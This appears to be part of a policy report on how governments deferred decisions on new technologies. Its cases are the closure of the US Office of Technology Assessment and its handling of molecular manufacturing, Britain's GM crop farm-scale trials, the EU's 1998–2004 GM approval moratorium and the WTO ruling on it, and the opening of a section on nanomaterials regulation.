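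George Brown, a member of the office's board, replied that no other agency had its scientific staff, its panels of outside experts or its governing board drawn equally from both parties. He also defended its pace, saying that a balanced study of a complex question takes a long time. Most assessments took one to two years, so the complaint about lateness is fair for bills already moving through Congress. It applies much less to molecular machines, because Congress needed an adviser on them that would still exist in thirty years.

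Amo Houghton, the Republican chairman of the office's board, tried to save the office's work by moving 140 of its jobs and $15 million to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate's appropriations committee objected that a merger would harm the Research Service, and the final bill gave the office only enough money to shut down. It closed on 29 September 1995, after producing about 750 reports. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

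The House committee expected the Research Service, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office, or GAO), the National Academy of Sciences and universities to take over whatever work was still necessary, but none of them was obliged to keep track of the questions the office had left open. In practice, only people who wanted a protoassembler were watching for one. In 2013, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, took in about $814,000, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which the office had listed as a new venture in 1991, took in $2,194.

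### The judgments of 2003 to 2006

The written criticism that the office had lacked appeared in 2003, when the chemistry magazine C&EN printed an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley had argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick to place single atoms and would stick to them. He added that machines that worked like enzymes might avoid these problems, but they would need water and so could not make most engineering materials. Drexler answered that the machines would not need fingers, because they would hold reactive molecules and press them together mechanically. None of GiveWell's interviewees suggested that the exchange had settled whether the technology is feasible.

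Congress returned to the subject that year, while preparing a law to fund nanotechnology. The House bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, including its main technical barriers and likely timeframe. The final Act called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules come together by themselves, as they do in a growing crystal. A commentator on Nanotechnology Now complained in December 2003 that the names were "similar enough to fool people". The head of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, defended the change by dismissing molecular manufacturing as science fiction.

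Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering gave the most dismissive answer, in 2004. Their report was mainly about materials that industry was already making, including the health risks of nanoparticles, but an annex considered self-replicating machines. The academies had "seen no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines" in peer-reviewed work, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. This finding was firmer than the American office's, but it rested on little evidence. GiveWell found that the relevant pages cited only the exchange with Smalley, one paper co-written by Drexler, and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. The academies were also judging Drexler's free-roaming machines of 1986, an idea he was then setting aside.

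The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) was the study Congress had ordered. Its committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices but limited for complex ones, because self-assembly cannot correct errors. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million joining steps, about 37 in 100 objects with a million parts would come out perfect. With ten million parts, only about one in 22,000 would.

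The committee then took up the broader question that Congress had removed from the Act, and found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It did not trust them as forecasts either, since no one had demonstrated many of the key steps. It wrote that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It likened the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's paper on space rockets, published in 1903, and to modern studies of a space elevator. (Rockets did reach space; nobody has built the elevator.)

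This was a second deferral, fifteen years after the first. The committee named no milestone, but to find out more it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. According to GiveWell, there was still no focused federal programme in 2015, although the government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology in general. Richard Jones, a British physicist, estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly.

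### What Congress lost, and what GAO rebuilt

After the office closed, Congress asked the National Academies for more studies, but its requests soon returned to their earlier level. GAO began producing technology assessments as a sideline in 2002, starting with a pilot on biometric checks at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16, fewer than one a year. The old office had averaged more than thirty publications a year, though its total of 750 includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings.

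The number of reports does not show whether Congress made worse decisions. In 2019 a study that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration found that members' access to expertise had declined on nearly every measure. Committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and hearings fell by 63 per cent between the Congress that began in 1979 and the one that began in 2015. The office's closure in 1995 can't explain all of this, because the declines are measured from well before then. But it removed a source of advice while Congress was also losing staff who could have used it. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the office had saved the government many times what it cost, though he gave no figure.

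The Academy's finding about early warning is more relevant to the 1991 milestone. The Academy found that no agency expressly claimed responsibility for giving Congress "horizon scans", short reports on technologies that may matter in future, although GAO had done some. So 24 years after the office closed, Congress still had no regular way to find out if a protoassembler was near.

In January 2019, GAO set up a larger team for science and technology assessment, with 49 staff and plans to grow to as many as 140, compared with the 190 jobs at the old office. The team has since taken on subjects such as artificial intelligence, but it also audits federal science programmes and advises on engineering costs, so only part of it does the old office's work. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service, and creating a congressional science adviser responsible for horizon scanning.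 It did not evaluate reviving the old office, because Congress had declined to revive it for almost 25 years. The House voted $6 million for a revival in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* reports that conservatives in particular still doubt the old model and dislike its political baggage.

### The cost so far

Nobody has built a protoassembler, although Drexler's earliest estimated date was 2001 and the proponents' latest was 2021. Researchers have made progress on the first steps. One project under the US Department of Energy aims to sharpen a microscope's silicon tip by removing unwanted atoms one at a time. Ultraviolet light would make a molecule on a surface highly reactive. Once the tip came within a few tenths of a nanometre, the molecule would bond to an atom on the tip and pull it off.

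CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has gone further. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described its microscope method. Merkle, who reviewed the 1991 report, is a co-author. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then placed carbon at chosen positions on a silicon surface. A month later, the company reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) that it could both add carbon atoms and remove silicon atoms. In all this work, a large laboratory instrument does the positioning, and no molecular machine builds another.

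The deferral has therefore done almost no harm. It halted no research, so patients and consumers lost no products, and the technology has injured no one because it doesn't exist. An early law would probably have done little good. Its drafters would have had to define machines that no one could describe, and would most likely have aimed at the self-replicating kind that Drexler abandoned thirteen years later.

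Putting off the question of feasibility, which is separate from regulation, may have delayed the technology. Drexler told GiveWell that disagreement over whether it can work was holding up its development. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science is hard. If Drexler is right, a modest research programme in the 1990s might have settled the question sooner, one way or the other. Basic steps like adding and removing single atoms were still publishable results in 2026, which favours Jones, but one would also expect this in a field that governments barely funded.

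## Britain's farm-scale trials of genetically modified crops, 1998 to 2004

In 1998, seed companies were almost ready to sell GM beet, maize and oilseed rape that could survive a powerful weedkiller. English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, feared that farmers who sprayed this weedkiller would wipe out the weeds that feed insects and birds. Ministers persuaded the companies to delay sales while scientists tested on working farms whether English Nature was right.

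### A halt by agreement

In February 1999, after a week of pressure from campaigners, five ministers wrote to Labour members of parliament that a formal moratorium would breach European law, according to Farmers Weekly's *Government delays GM crops* (1999). One of the crops, a fodder maize called Chardon LL, had held a marketing consent for the whole European Union since August 1998. The government therefore relied on the goodwill of the companies, which had already agreed to a one-year freeze due to expire in November 1999.

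On 5 November 1999 the environment minister, Michael Meacher, announced a three-year renewal of the agreement with SCIMAC, an industry body. McCarthy (1999), in *GM crops*, reported that this made up the four years English Nature had asked for, a request that had at first annoyed the prime minister, Tony Blair. A minister explained in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, that there would be no general cultivation of GM crops in that time and that the companies would make no direct profit from the trials. The last planting would be in 2002. The agreement, as Meacher quoted it in Hansard (2002), ruled out any extension "without further negotiation".

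Meacher promised that commercial planting would never happen if the trials revealed "significant damage" to wildlife, but did not say how much damage would count as significant. The Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group in the House of Commons, noticed the omission. According to the news service edie, it wanted the trials to stop until the government had drawn up a protocol stating when there was enough information to lift the halt.

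### What the scientists tested

Earlier small-scale comparisons had suggested that the added gene itself did almost no ecological harm. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire, one of the trial scientists, writes that the worry was about the weedkiller used on genetically modified herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) crops. In an ordinary crop, farmers spray mostly around sowing time, because a later dose strong enough to kill large weeds might kill the crop too. A tolerant crop lets them spray glyphosate or glufosinate ammonium over the growing plants. Farmers grow beet, maize and rape as a break between cereals, and Squire thought these break years were probably the last general chance for broad-leaved weeds to set seed.

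The scientists therefore asked whether a GM crop, managed as its maker recommended, would leave more or less wildlife in the field than the conventional crop managed in the usual way. They started from the hypothesis that there would be no difference.

The Centre for Ecology and Hydrology, Rothamsted Research and the Scottish Crop Research Institute ran the trials together. They sowed half of each field with the GM variety and the other half with a conventional one. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and history, so a consistent difference between them probably came from how the crops were managed. Fields vary so much from year to year that a few sites would have proved little. Two statisticians, Joe Perry and Peter Rothery, led the design work, and the team concluded that it needed 60 to 75 sites for each crop.

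*Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which later reused the trial data, reports that the consortium used 266 fields: 68 of maize, 67 of spring-sown oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter-sown oilseed rape. Researchers took samples at fixed points along up to 12 lines in each half-field, each running 32 metres in from the edge. They counted weeds, the seeds the weeds shed, seeds already in the soil, ground beetles, slugs and snails. They caught insects by holding a suction device over the weeds and soil for ten seconds, five times at each point. Farmers chose their own weedkillers for the conventional half, and their choices later caused most of the trials' problems.

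An independent Scientific Steering Committee approved the design and reviewed the papers before they went to a journal. The scientists kept the results even from the heads of their own institutes. The committee's chairman, Chris Pollock, was later criticised as a supporter of GM technology, and by the time ministers took advice on the results, he also chaired the body that advised them. Giving him both roles was unwise, although the findings were unfavourable to two of the first three crops.

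Protesters damaged some sites. Squire says they destroyed little data, and that some farmers had a much harder time than the scientists. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, later pointed out that if the protesters had succeeded, the government would have had no evidence for refusing two of the crops.

### The results of October 2003

The consortium published its findings for the three spring-sown crops on 16 October 2003, a year after the steering committee's advice was expected under the agreement. GM beet and GM spring rape were worse for wildlife than the conventional crops, and GM maize was better.

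Squire explains why. Conventional weedkillers in beet and rape removed the first flush of weeds but generally spared later ones, which grew to a moderate size under the crop and shed seed. The GM regime killed the later weeds as well, and any survivors were smaller and produced little or no seed. In maize, the conventional weedkillers were so effective that the GM regime left more weeds standing. The numbers of animals that feed on weeds and dead plants also changed, as did the numbers of their predators.

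The differences between GM and conventional management were small compared with those between crop species. Beckett told the Commons that the best and worst crops for the environment in the trials were both conventional.

Results for winter rape, by far the most widely grown break crop in Britain, came only after the government had made its decision, and they were less clear-cut. Fields under the GM regime had fewer broad-leaved weeds but more grasses, and fewer bees and butterflies, which depend on the flowers of broad-leaved weeds.

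Supporters of genetically modified crops argued that farmers could compensate elsewhere on the farm for the loss of weeds. Squire replied that no experiment could test that claim, and that farmers had not done so voluntarily when they moved to winter cereals or adopted stronger weedkillers.

The results were also narrower than many headlines implied. The government's statutory advisers, the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), noted that a herbicide-tolerant crop bred by conventional methods would probably have had similar effects, and that the trials provided no evidence on the safety of genetic modification in general or the spread of genes to other plants. SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004) reproduces this advice.

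### The atrazine dispute

About three-quarters of the farmers in the maize trials sprayed the conventional half of their fields with atrazine, often before the weeds came up. This was normal practice, but the EU was withdrawing atrazine, mainly because it persists and gets into groundwater. GM maize had looked good compared with a method that British farmers would soon have to stop using.

Soon after the results came out, the science journalist Dickson reported the objection that GM maize seemed harmless chiefly because atrazine was so toxic to wildlife. ACRE considered this in January 2004 and judged the trial sound, but asked for more work on what would happen once atrazine was no longer used.

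Perry and colleagues then reanalysed the trial data. They compared GM maize with conventional maize grown without atrazine, and forecast how many weeds would survive under the weedkillers likely to replace it. The Independent reported that fields of GM maize had about 1.5 times as much wildlife as conventional fields without atrazine, and that this advantage was about a third smaller than the scientists had first stated. Perry concluded that the benefit would shrink but not disappear.

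The paper appeared in *Nature* on 5 March 2004, the day the Environmental Audit Committee published its report. In a press release that campaigners reposted in GMWatch's *Blair uniting the nation against him no basis for GM approvals* (2004), the committee called the maize comparison "unsatisfactory, indeed invalid". The members unanimously wanted a new trial against maize grown without atrazine, and no commercial planting until it was done. They also wanted future assessments to last at least four years.

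In the Commons four days later, the committee's chairman, Peter Ainsworth, asked how four half-fields without triazines, the chemical family that includes atrazine, could be a valid basis for the decision. Beckett answered that the analysis had included about 26 fields managed in different ways. Both figures are probably right, because only four fields had no triazine and the researchers used the others to estimate the effect of regimes in between.

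On 9 March, Beckett also assured members that the reanalysis came from independent scientists who had not conducted the trials (Hansard, 2004). This was wrong. Perry had led the statistical design, and Beckett's junior minister, Elliot Morley, told the House in May that the trial scientists had written the paper. Their involvement does not make the analysis faulty, and reviewers for *Nature* had checked it, but a minister defending a disputed result should not have presented the analysis as an outside opinion.

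In May the committee, still unconvinced, called the government's reply "clearly unsatisfactory", according to Farmers Weekly's *Committee slams GM decision*. Ainsworth said no one yet knew whether GM maize would be better or worse for wildlife than conventional maize. Morley complained that the committee had never called the trial scientists as witnesses. Ainsworth replied that the scientists had sent a page and a half of "unilluminating" written evidence, and that the committee had heard from the chairman of the steering committee.

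Perry's analysis suggests that GM maize would more likely than not have kept some advantage, but it used too few triazine-free fields to estimate the size of that advantage with much confidence. A new trial would have settled the question. However, the consent for Chardon LL ran out in October 2006, before a four-year trial beginning in 2004 could have finished, so asking for that trial amounted in practice to refusing the crop.

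### The government's decision and Bayer's withdrawal

On 13 January 2004 ACRE advised that GM beet and spring rape, grown as in the trials, would harm weeds and probably the birds and other animals that depend on them, but that maize grown the same way would not. English Nature gave ministers much the same advice.

Beckett announced the decision on 9 March. Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and the rape anywhere in the EU under the management the scientists had tested. It agreed in principle to growing the maize, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in some other way that did no environmental harm. The company would also have to monitor weedkiller use on conventional maize and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its consent after October 2006. Beckett did not expect any planting before spring 2005, which left at most two growing seasons.

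The variety also had to be added to the national seed list, which required the agreement of Wales and Scotland, and campaigners thought both were reluctant. The government wanted a statutory code to keep GM and other crops apart, and proposed that the GM industry should pay for any scheme to compensate farmers for GM contamination. The industry had refused to accept that liability, and insurers would not cover it.

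Three weeks later, on 31 March, the German company Bayer CropScience abandoned the maize in Britain. It said the government's constraints had made the crop "economically non viable", according to Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004).

### Evidence, the market and the public

The decision on beet and rape tells us little about what moved ministers, because the evidence and public opinion pointed the same way. A national debate that the government had sponsored in 2003 found general unease and little support for early planting. (Beckett told the Commons that an independent evaluation of the exercise had found opinion somewhat less hostile than the organisers reported.)

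Maize is the better test of whether ministers followed scientific advice or public opinion, because here the two conflicted. Ministers followed their scientific advisers, although a cabinet committee warned in leaked minutes that the public was "unlikely to be receptive". Meacher, by then out of government, told the Commons that the biotechnology companies' interests, and no doubt the White House, had driven the decision. Beckett denied it. If ministers had wanted chiefly to please the companies, they would hardly have opposed two of the three crops and attached conditions to the third that its maker found unacceptable.

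Still, the government's approval of GM maize did not lead to any being planted. Almost all the big supermarkets had promised customers food free of GM ingredients, so there was little demand. According to Meacher in Hansard (2004) for 5 May, the number of research trials had fallen from 140 to 42 to one in successive years. Some of the constraints Bayer complained of, such as the limits on weedkiller, came out of the trials. Others, such as the planned compensation scheme, responded to public worries that the trials had not addressed. The scientific findings therefore decided, at least formally, whether beet and rape would be grown, while the market and public opinion decided this for maize.

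In practice, the voluntary agreement mainly held back the maize. Neither the beet nor the rape had the EU consent it needed, and the EU's halt on new approvals from 1998 to 2004 would have prevented British farmers from growing either crop commercially during the trials anyway.

### What the trials cost and what they taught

Meacher stated in Hansard (2003) that the ecological studies cost the government £5.9 million over four years, or about £22,000 a field. This was a third more than the £4.4 million ministers had estimated in 2000. SCIMAC's members provided and managed the crops at their own expense, and the government had no figure for what they spent. Newspapers expected the delay to cost the industry millions of pounds.

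The loss to everyone else was probably small. The prime minister's strategy unit concluded that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only "small and limited benefits", though later ones might offer more. The halt also prevented some harm that would otherwise have been hard to notice, because no country already growing herbicide-tolerant crops had carried out a large ecological study of them.

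Waiting was most valuable for rape, because planting it is the hardest to undo. Maize has no wild relatives in Britain and its seeds rarely survive the winter. Rape seed can persist for more than ten years on roadsides and disturbed ground, and the trials themselves spread some. In 2003 Squire's group warned that the old trial sites could not be sure of meeting a proposed limit of 0.5 per cent GM seed in the next rape harvest. Staying under it would require fewer than one stray plant per two square metres. The government asked farmers not to sow rape on those fields that year. Scientists learned of this risk from separate research on how pollen and seed spread, because the wildlife trials were not designed to measure it.

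Beckett said Britain could impose conditions on a GM crop for its effect on weeds but had "nothing like the influence" over conventional crops, although their effects could be just as great. ACRE set up a subgroup to look at the wider question. Ecologists have continued to use the counts, for instance in *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape*, which compares ordinary fields with crops grown for fuel.

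No one expected another set of trials on this scale soon. *The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK*, a review of the trials, attributes this to the cost to the government and the companies, the time the work took, and the hostility of the campaign groups.

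## The European Union's halt on new GM crops, 1998 to 2004

British ministers delayed GM crops until they had the results of an experiment, while most other European Union governments waited until new laws were in place, even when scientific committees had already judged a product safe. Between October 1998 and May 2004 the EU approved no new GM product. No law or formal decision ordered the halt, so it became known as the de facto moratorium.

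### How approval was supposed to work

Under *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990), one approval covered the whole Community. A company applied in the country where it first wanted to sell the crop, and supplied field-trial results and an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. That country's authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to forward it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, with a favourable opinion. The other countries then had 60 days to object, with reasons. If none objected, the first country had to give its consent.

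If a country objected and the authorities could not agree, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national representatives. If too few of them supported the draft, it went to the member states' ministers in the Council. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt the draft itself.

A group of governments could therefore slow an approval but could not stop it just by withholding their votes. The fixed deadlines added up to about eight months, not counting the committee stage or any wait for missing data. A country could still provisionally ban an approved crop on its own territory if it had good reason to think the crop was a risk.

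The procedure worked at first. *Chronology*, a Canadian account of the dispute, counts 18 approvals between 1994 and 1998. But in 1997 some governments began banning products the EU had approved, and in 1998 France held up three maize strains the EU had already cleared. The EU's highest court ruled in March 2000 that France had no right to do so. According to a summary in InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the court held that the country that forwarded an application must consent once the Commission has decided in favour.

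### The French citizens' conference

The French parliament's technology assessment office studied GM crops from January to June 1998 and, as part of that study, organised the country's first "citizens' conference". Fourteen citizens spent three weekends learning about the subject. On 20 and 21 June, in Paris, they publicly questioned experts and interested parties on the issues they found most contentious. *In search of "technological democracy"*, by Joly, Marris and Hermitte, examines the conference from the panel's side and describes how its members worked out their role alongside the experts.

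Delvenne classes the French office among those that only brief members of parliament, so such a public event was unusual for it. The member of parliament who wrote the office's report heard all these views and then took a personal position on the crops' effects on the environment, health, farming and developing countries. According to EPTA's *From understanding genes to making use of them* (1998), a summary from the network of European assessment offices, the report's many recommendations dealt with how to introduce GM plants and were meant to make the process transparent and democratic. A year later the French government was leading an attempt to stop new approvals altogether.

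### The declarations of June 1999

EU environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 to revise the 1990 directive. Two groups of governments issued statements there, which the Danish parliament's European committee reproduced in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (Europaudvalget, 1999). Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new approvals suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. They wanted to restore "public and market confidence".

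Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden said they would approve nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on the environment or health. Taken literally, this condition was harder to meet, because legislators can pass a labelling law by a known date but no study can prove that a crop has no adverse effect at all. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement. British officials thought the French plan would break EU law.

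Jürgen Trittin, the German environment minister, told reporters that the result would be "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that", according to India Environment Portal's *Moratorium on GMOs*. The Commission had put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM crops might endanger a butterfly, The Independent reported. But it responded to the French declaration by saying that a general suspension was impractical and that it had "a clear legal obligation" to keep processing applications, according to BioWorld. The Commission ran the procedure and could approve a crop when ministers failed to act, so the five governments could hardly have kept up the halt for years without its cooperation.

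### Conditions that kept changing

At the same meeting, ministers agreed on most of the revised directive. edie's *EU environment ministers freeze GMO authorisations* (1999) lists the main changes: approvals would last at most ten years, authorities could consider ethics as well as science, and tracing would be compulsory. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), whose definitions later also covered gene-edited plants, took effect in October 2002. The Commission had expected it to end the halt, but by then governments were asking for more:

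| Date | Governments | What they wanted before new approvals |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg | Adoption of rules on labelling and tracing |
| October 2001 | Austria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | Labelling and tracing rules in operation |
| December 2002 | Denmark | A law on liability for environmental damage |
| January 2003 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Sweden | Rules on growing GM and other crops side by side, before any approval of seeds for planting |

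These dates come from the Canadian chronology, and Canada was a party to the later trade dispute, but the Commission made the same complaint. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, said some governments would probably "take every chance to move the goal posts". A Commission spokeswoman said the halt had no legal basis and was "a political problem". David Byrne, the health commissioner, said of the planned rules, "This is not a public health issue; this is a consumer choice issue."

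The charge is a little unfair to Denmark. Ministers had discussed liability in June 1999 without agreeing on it, and the five governments had named it as a condition at a later meeting in Paris, according to BioWorld.

### What ended the halt

The United States and Canada complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined them the next day. That year the EU passed the rules the five governments had originally asked for. One regulation required a label on all food made from GM crops, even refined oil. The other required businesses to record GM products and pass that information to their buyers. Both applied from 18 April 2004.

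Eight days later, ministers voted on a sweet corn called Bt11, which makes its own insecticide. Its developer, Novartis (later Syngenta), had applied for approval in the Netherlands in February 1999. The Dutch assessors and the EU's Scientific Committee on Food had both found it as safe as ordinary sweet corn. Six governments voted for it, six voted against and three abstained, according to the Commission's announcement, published in Times Higher Education as *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004). Because the ministers had reached no decision, the Commission made the decision and approved the corn on 19 May, five years and three months after the application.

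In 1999, five governments promised to hold out for labelling and tracing rules. After those rules took effect, four of them still voted against the corn, and only Italy changed sides. The halt ended because the Commission was now willing to decide without the objectors, as it could also have done under the 1990 directive. The new rules made that easier to defend, and the trade complaint gave the Commission more reason not to delay further. One cannot tell from the order of events which mattered more.

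The approval allowed imports for food but did not let farmers grow the corn. It changed less than it seemed to, because European food and animal feed had contained Bt11 grain since 1998, in products such as maize oil, flour and syrup.

National bans outlasted the halt. In June 2005 ministers voted to keep restrictions on eight approved GM products in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. Times Higher Education's *Council's refusal to lift national restrictions casts doubt over GMO rules* (2005) reported that this was the first time a qualified majority, the weighted majority that Council decisions need, had opposed the Commission on GM products. In December 2006 only four of the 25 governments supported the Commission's attempt to make Austria lift its bans on two GM maize varieties.

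### The ruling of 2006

The WTO panel's report, *European Communities* (2006), appeared on 29 September 2006, more than two years after approvals had resumed. The EU had denied that there had ever been a general halt, but the panel found that one had lasted from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. It blamed acts or omissions by the five governments, the Commission or both, according to a one-page summary of the case, *EC – Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. It also found "undue delay" in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined, according to the US trade representative's case history, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

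The WTO panel took "undue delay" to mean an unjustifiable loss of time, and gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. Oliva and Zarrilli (2007), in *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body, cite a GM potato application that had been pending for more than seven years. The panel still did not think the complainants had shown that the delay was undue.

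The panel rejected two possible justifications for the general halt. The first was that the old EU law was inadequate. The panel answered that rules the EU had not yet adopted were not EU requirements, and that the EU could have attached extra conditions to each approval. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel answered that governments can reach a decision even when evidence is thin. They may take the time they reasonably need to check that a product meets their rules, it said, but without limits this freedom would "swallow the discipline".

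WTO rules do allow a government to impose temporary restrictions when the relevant evidence is insufficient, provided it bases them on what is known, looks for the missing information, and reviews them within a reasonable time. These conditions are close to a legal definition of a justified deferral. The panel found that the national bans on approved products failed the requirement of insufficient evidence, because EU-level assessments of those products already existed and were favourable.

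The EU had argued that evidence can be good enough for a risk assessment but too imprecise for a legislature that wants a high level of protection. Oliva and Zarrilli take this argument seriously. The panel's reading might allow one country's risk assessment to prevent every other country from acting provisionally. They add that the WTO's appeal judges seemed to reason differently in an earlier dispute over hormones in beef. The EU did not appeal, so those judges never considered the point in this case.

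The panel did not decide whether GM products are safe, and nobody had asked it whether the EU's approval law was legal. It declined to say whether the precautionary principle, which allows action against serious threats before the science is certain, is part of general international law. It classed the halt as a decision about procedure, so the treaty's requirement of a risk assessment did not apply, and it did not decide whether the halt had a scientific basis. The law professor Sungjoon Cho, in a 2006 note for the American Society of International Law, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, thinks the panel could have treated the halt as a health measure and avoided the harder question by not doing so.

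### What the halt cost

US industry groups claimed that the halt had cost American exporters about $300 million a year since 1998, according to *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Over the five and a half years of the halt, that would be about $1.7 billion. The groups had an interest in a high figure, and the figure covers only American exporters' losses. If European buyers bought ordinary maize elsewhere, other exporters gained some of that money.

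Economists estimate the income that European farmers lost by multiplying the area farmers would have planted by the gain per hectare, and both figures are guesses. Franke, Breukers and colleagues (2011), in *Sustainability of current GM crop cultivation*, reviewed studies of soya, maize and cotton and concluded that a GM crop's effects depend on the place and the year, so results from one region do not carry over to others. The estimated gain also depends on which variety the GM crop is compared with. Farmers want to know whether it beats the best ordinary variety on sale, but companies often put the first GM traits into older varieties. Estimates of the greenhouse gas emissions that GM crops would have saved also assume that higher yields in Europe would have led farmers elsewhere to use less land.

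Comparing approval times in Europe and the United States also does not measure cost unless we assume that farmers would have planted each crop soon after approval and that the faster system checked crops thoroughly enough.

Justus Wesseler, the economist whose estimate for Europe the OECD cites, asks how large an irreversible harm would have to be to justify waiting, without predicting the harm itself. The threshold depends on the benefit forgone, so if GM crops would have earned European farmers little, even a small irreversible harm would justify a delay. The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of that benefit, and the method assumes that people learn something while they wait. The EU's case is weak on learning because most of the conditions that governments set were laws, and passing a law does not show whether a crop is harmful. Britain's farm trials did produce evidence on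 that question.

Defenders of the halt can reply that it protected consumers' ability to choose. Once GM and ordinary grain have mixed in unlabelled food, shoppers cannot avoid the GM grain and the trade is slow to separate the two, so putting labelling first also helps prevent a mixture that is hard to undo. The panel answered that the EU could have attached labelling conditions to each approval. That is only partly convincing, because a condition on one company's product would not have covered the GM products already on sale.

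The halt does not seem to have restored trust, at least among food companies. A week after the approval of Bt11 sweet corn, Syngenta said it would not sell the corn because the food industry would not stock it. Syngenta's director general said the approval had "no financial impact" on the company, according to Times Higher Education's *Syngenta decides not to market GM product in the EU after all* (2004). This suggests that the halt kept few GM foods from willing buyers. But governments had refused to approve such products for six years, which may also have helped to put buyers off.

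Plantings are just as hard to interpret. In 2006, Spain grew 60,000 hectares of GM maize and five other EU countries grew about 8,500 between them, together roughly one in every 1,500 of the 102 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. Low demand is one explanation, but national bans and the small number of approved varieties also kept the area down.

The exporters' figure leaves out a cost that may have been larger. The United States told the panel that the EU's halt had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research. The EU replied that it was defending every country's right to assess risks carefully. It is unclear how much the EU influenced those decisions. Oliva and Zarrilli list other reasons why countries differ on GM crops, including dependence on farm exports, reliance on food aid and the capacity to assess risks. Several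 governments in sub-Saharan Africa also based their strict rules on a UN treaty, the Biosafety Protocol.

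## Nanomaterials in Britain and the European Union, 2003 to 2026

While the EU kept new GM crops off the market and rewrote its laws, companies were selling sun creams, tennis rackets and coatings that contained engineered nanomaterials, and neither Britain nor the EU stopped them. Nanomaterials have a structure between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Experts said early on that they could not tell how dangerous some of these materials were. Governments agreed and promised research, but the EU did not settle its definition of a nanomaterial until 2022.

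### Why size matters, and why the rules ignored it

As a particle shrinks, a larger share of its material lies at the surface, where chemical reactions take place. One gram of titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, contains about 580 times as many particles at 30 nanometres across as at 250, with about eight times the surface area. Other properties can change too. *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), a review by the British government's top scientific advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, gives the example of gold. Gold is normally among the least reactive elements, but gold nanoparticles are an effective catalyst, and at about 2 nanometres they can bind to DNA.

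*Nanotechnology*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Hansen, Maynard and colleagues, traces the first evidence of harm to 1990. That year, researchers found that 30-nanometre titanium dioxide particles inflamed rats' lungs far more than 250-nanometre particles did. Two years later the same group reported that surface area predicted the damage better than weight did, although two later teams found no such link.

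Most nanomaterials probably pose no new danger, because manufacturers fix them inside a solid, such as a racket frame. The concern is free particles, which people can inhale or swallow and which can wash into rivers.

Chemicals law took no account of particle size. Regulators identify a substance by a registry number based on its molecular structure, so silver nanoparticles have the same number as the silver in a spoon. REACH, the EU chemicals law that took effect in 2007, requires companies to register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and to assess its safety above ten tonnes. If nanosilver counts as ordinary silver, a company can rely on existing data about silver, but if it counts as a new substance, many makers will produce too little to reach the thresholds. One consultancy put world production of carbon nanotubes and fibres at 65 tonnes in 2006, so at most six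 companies could have made ten tonnes each.

Standard safety tests might not have helped much either. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by weight and expect a larger dose to do more harm. But nanoparticles tend to clump together, and at low concentrations they may form smaller clumps, which could be more harmful than larger ones.

### The academies' advice of 2004

In June 2003 Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. The resulting report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), dismissed self-replicating machines in an annex, but its conclusions about ordinary nanomaterials were much less confident.

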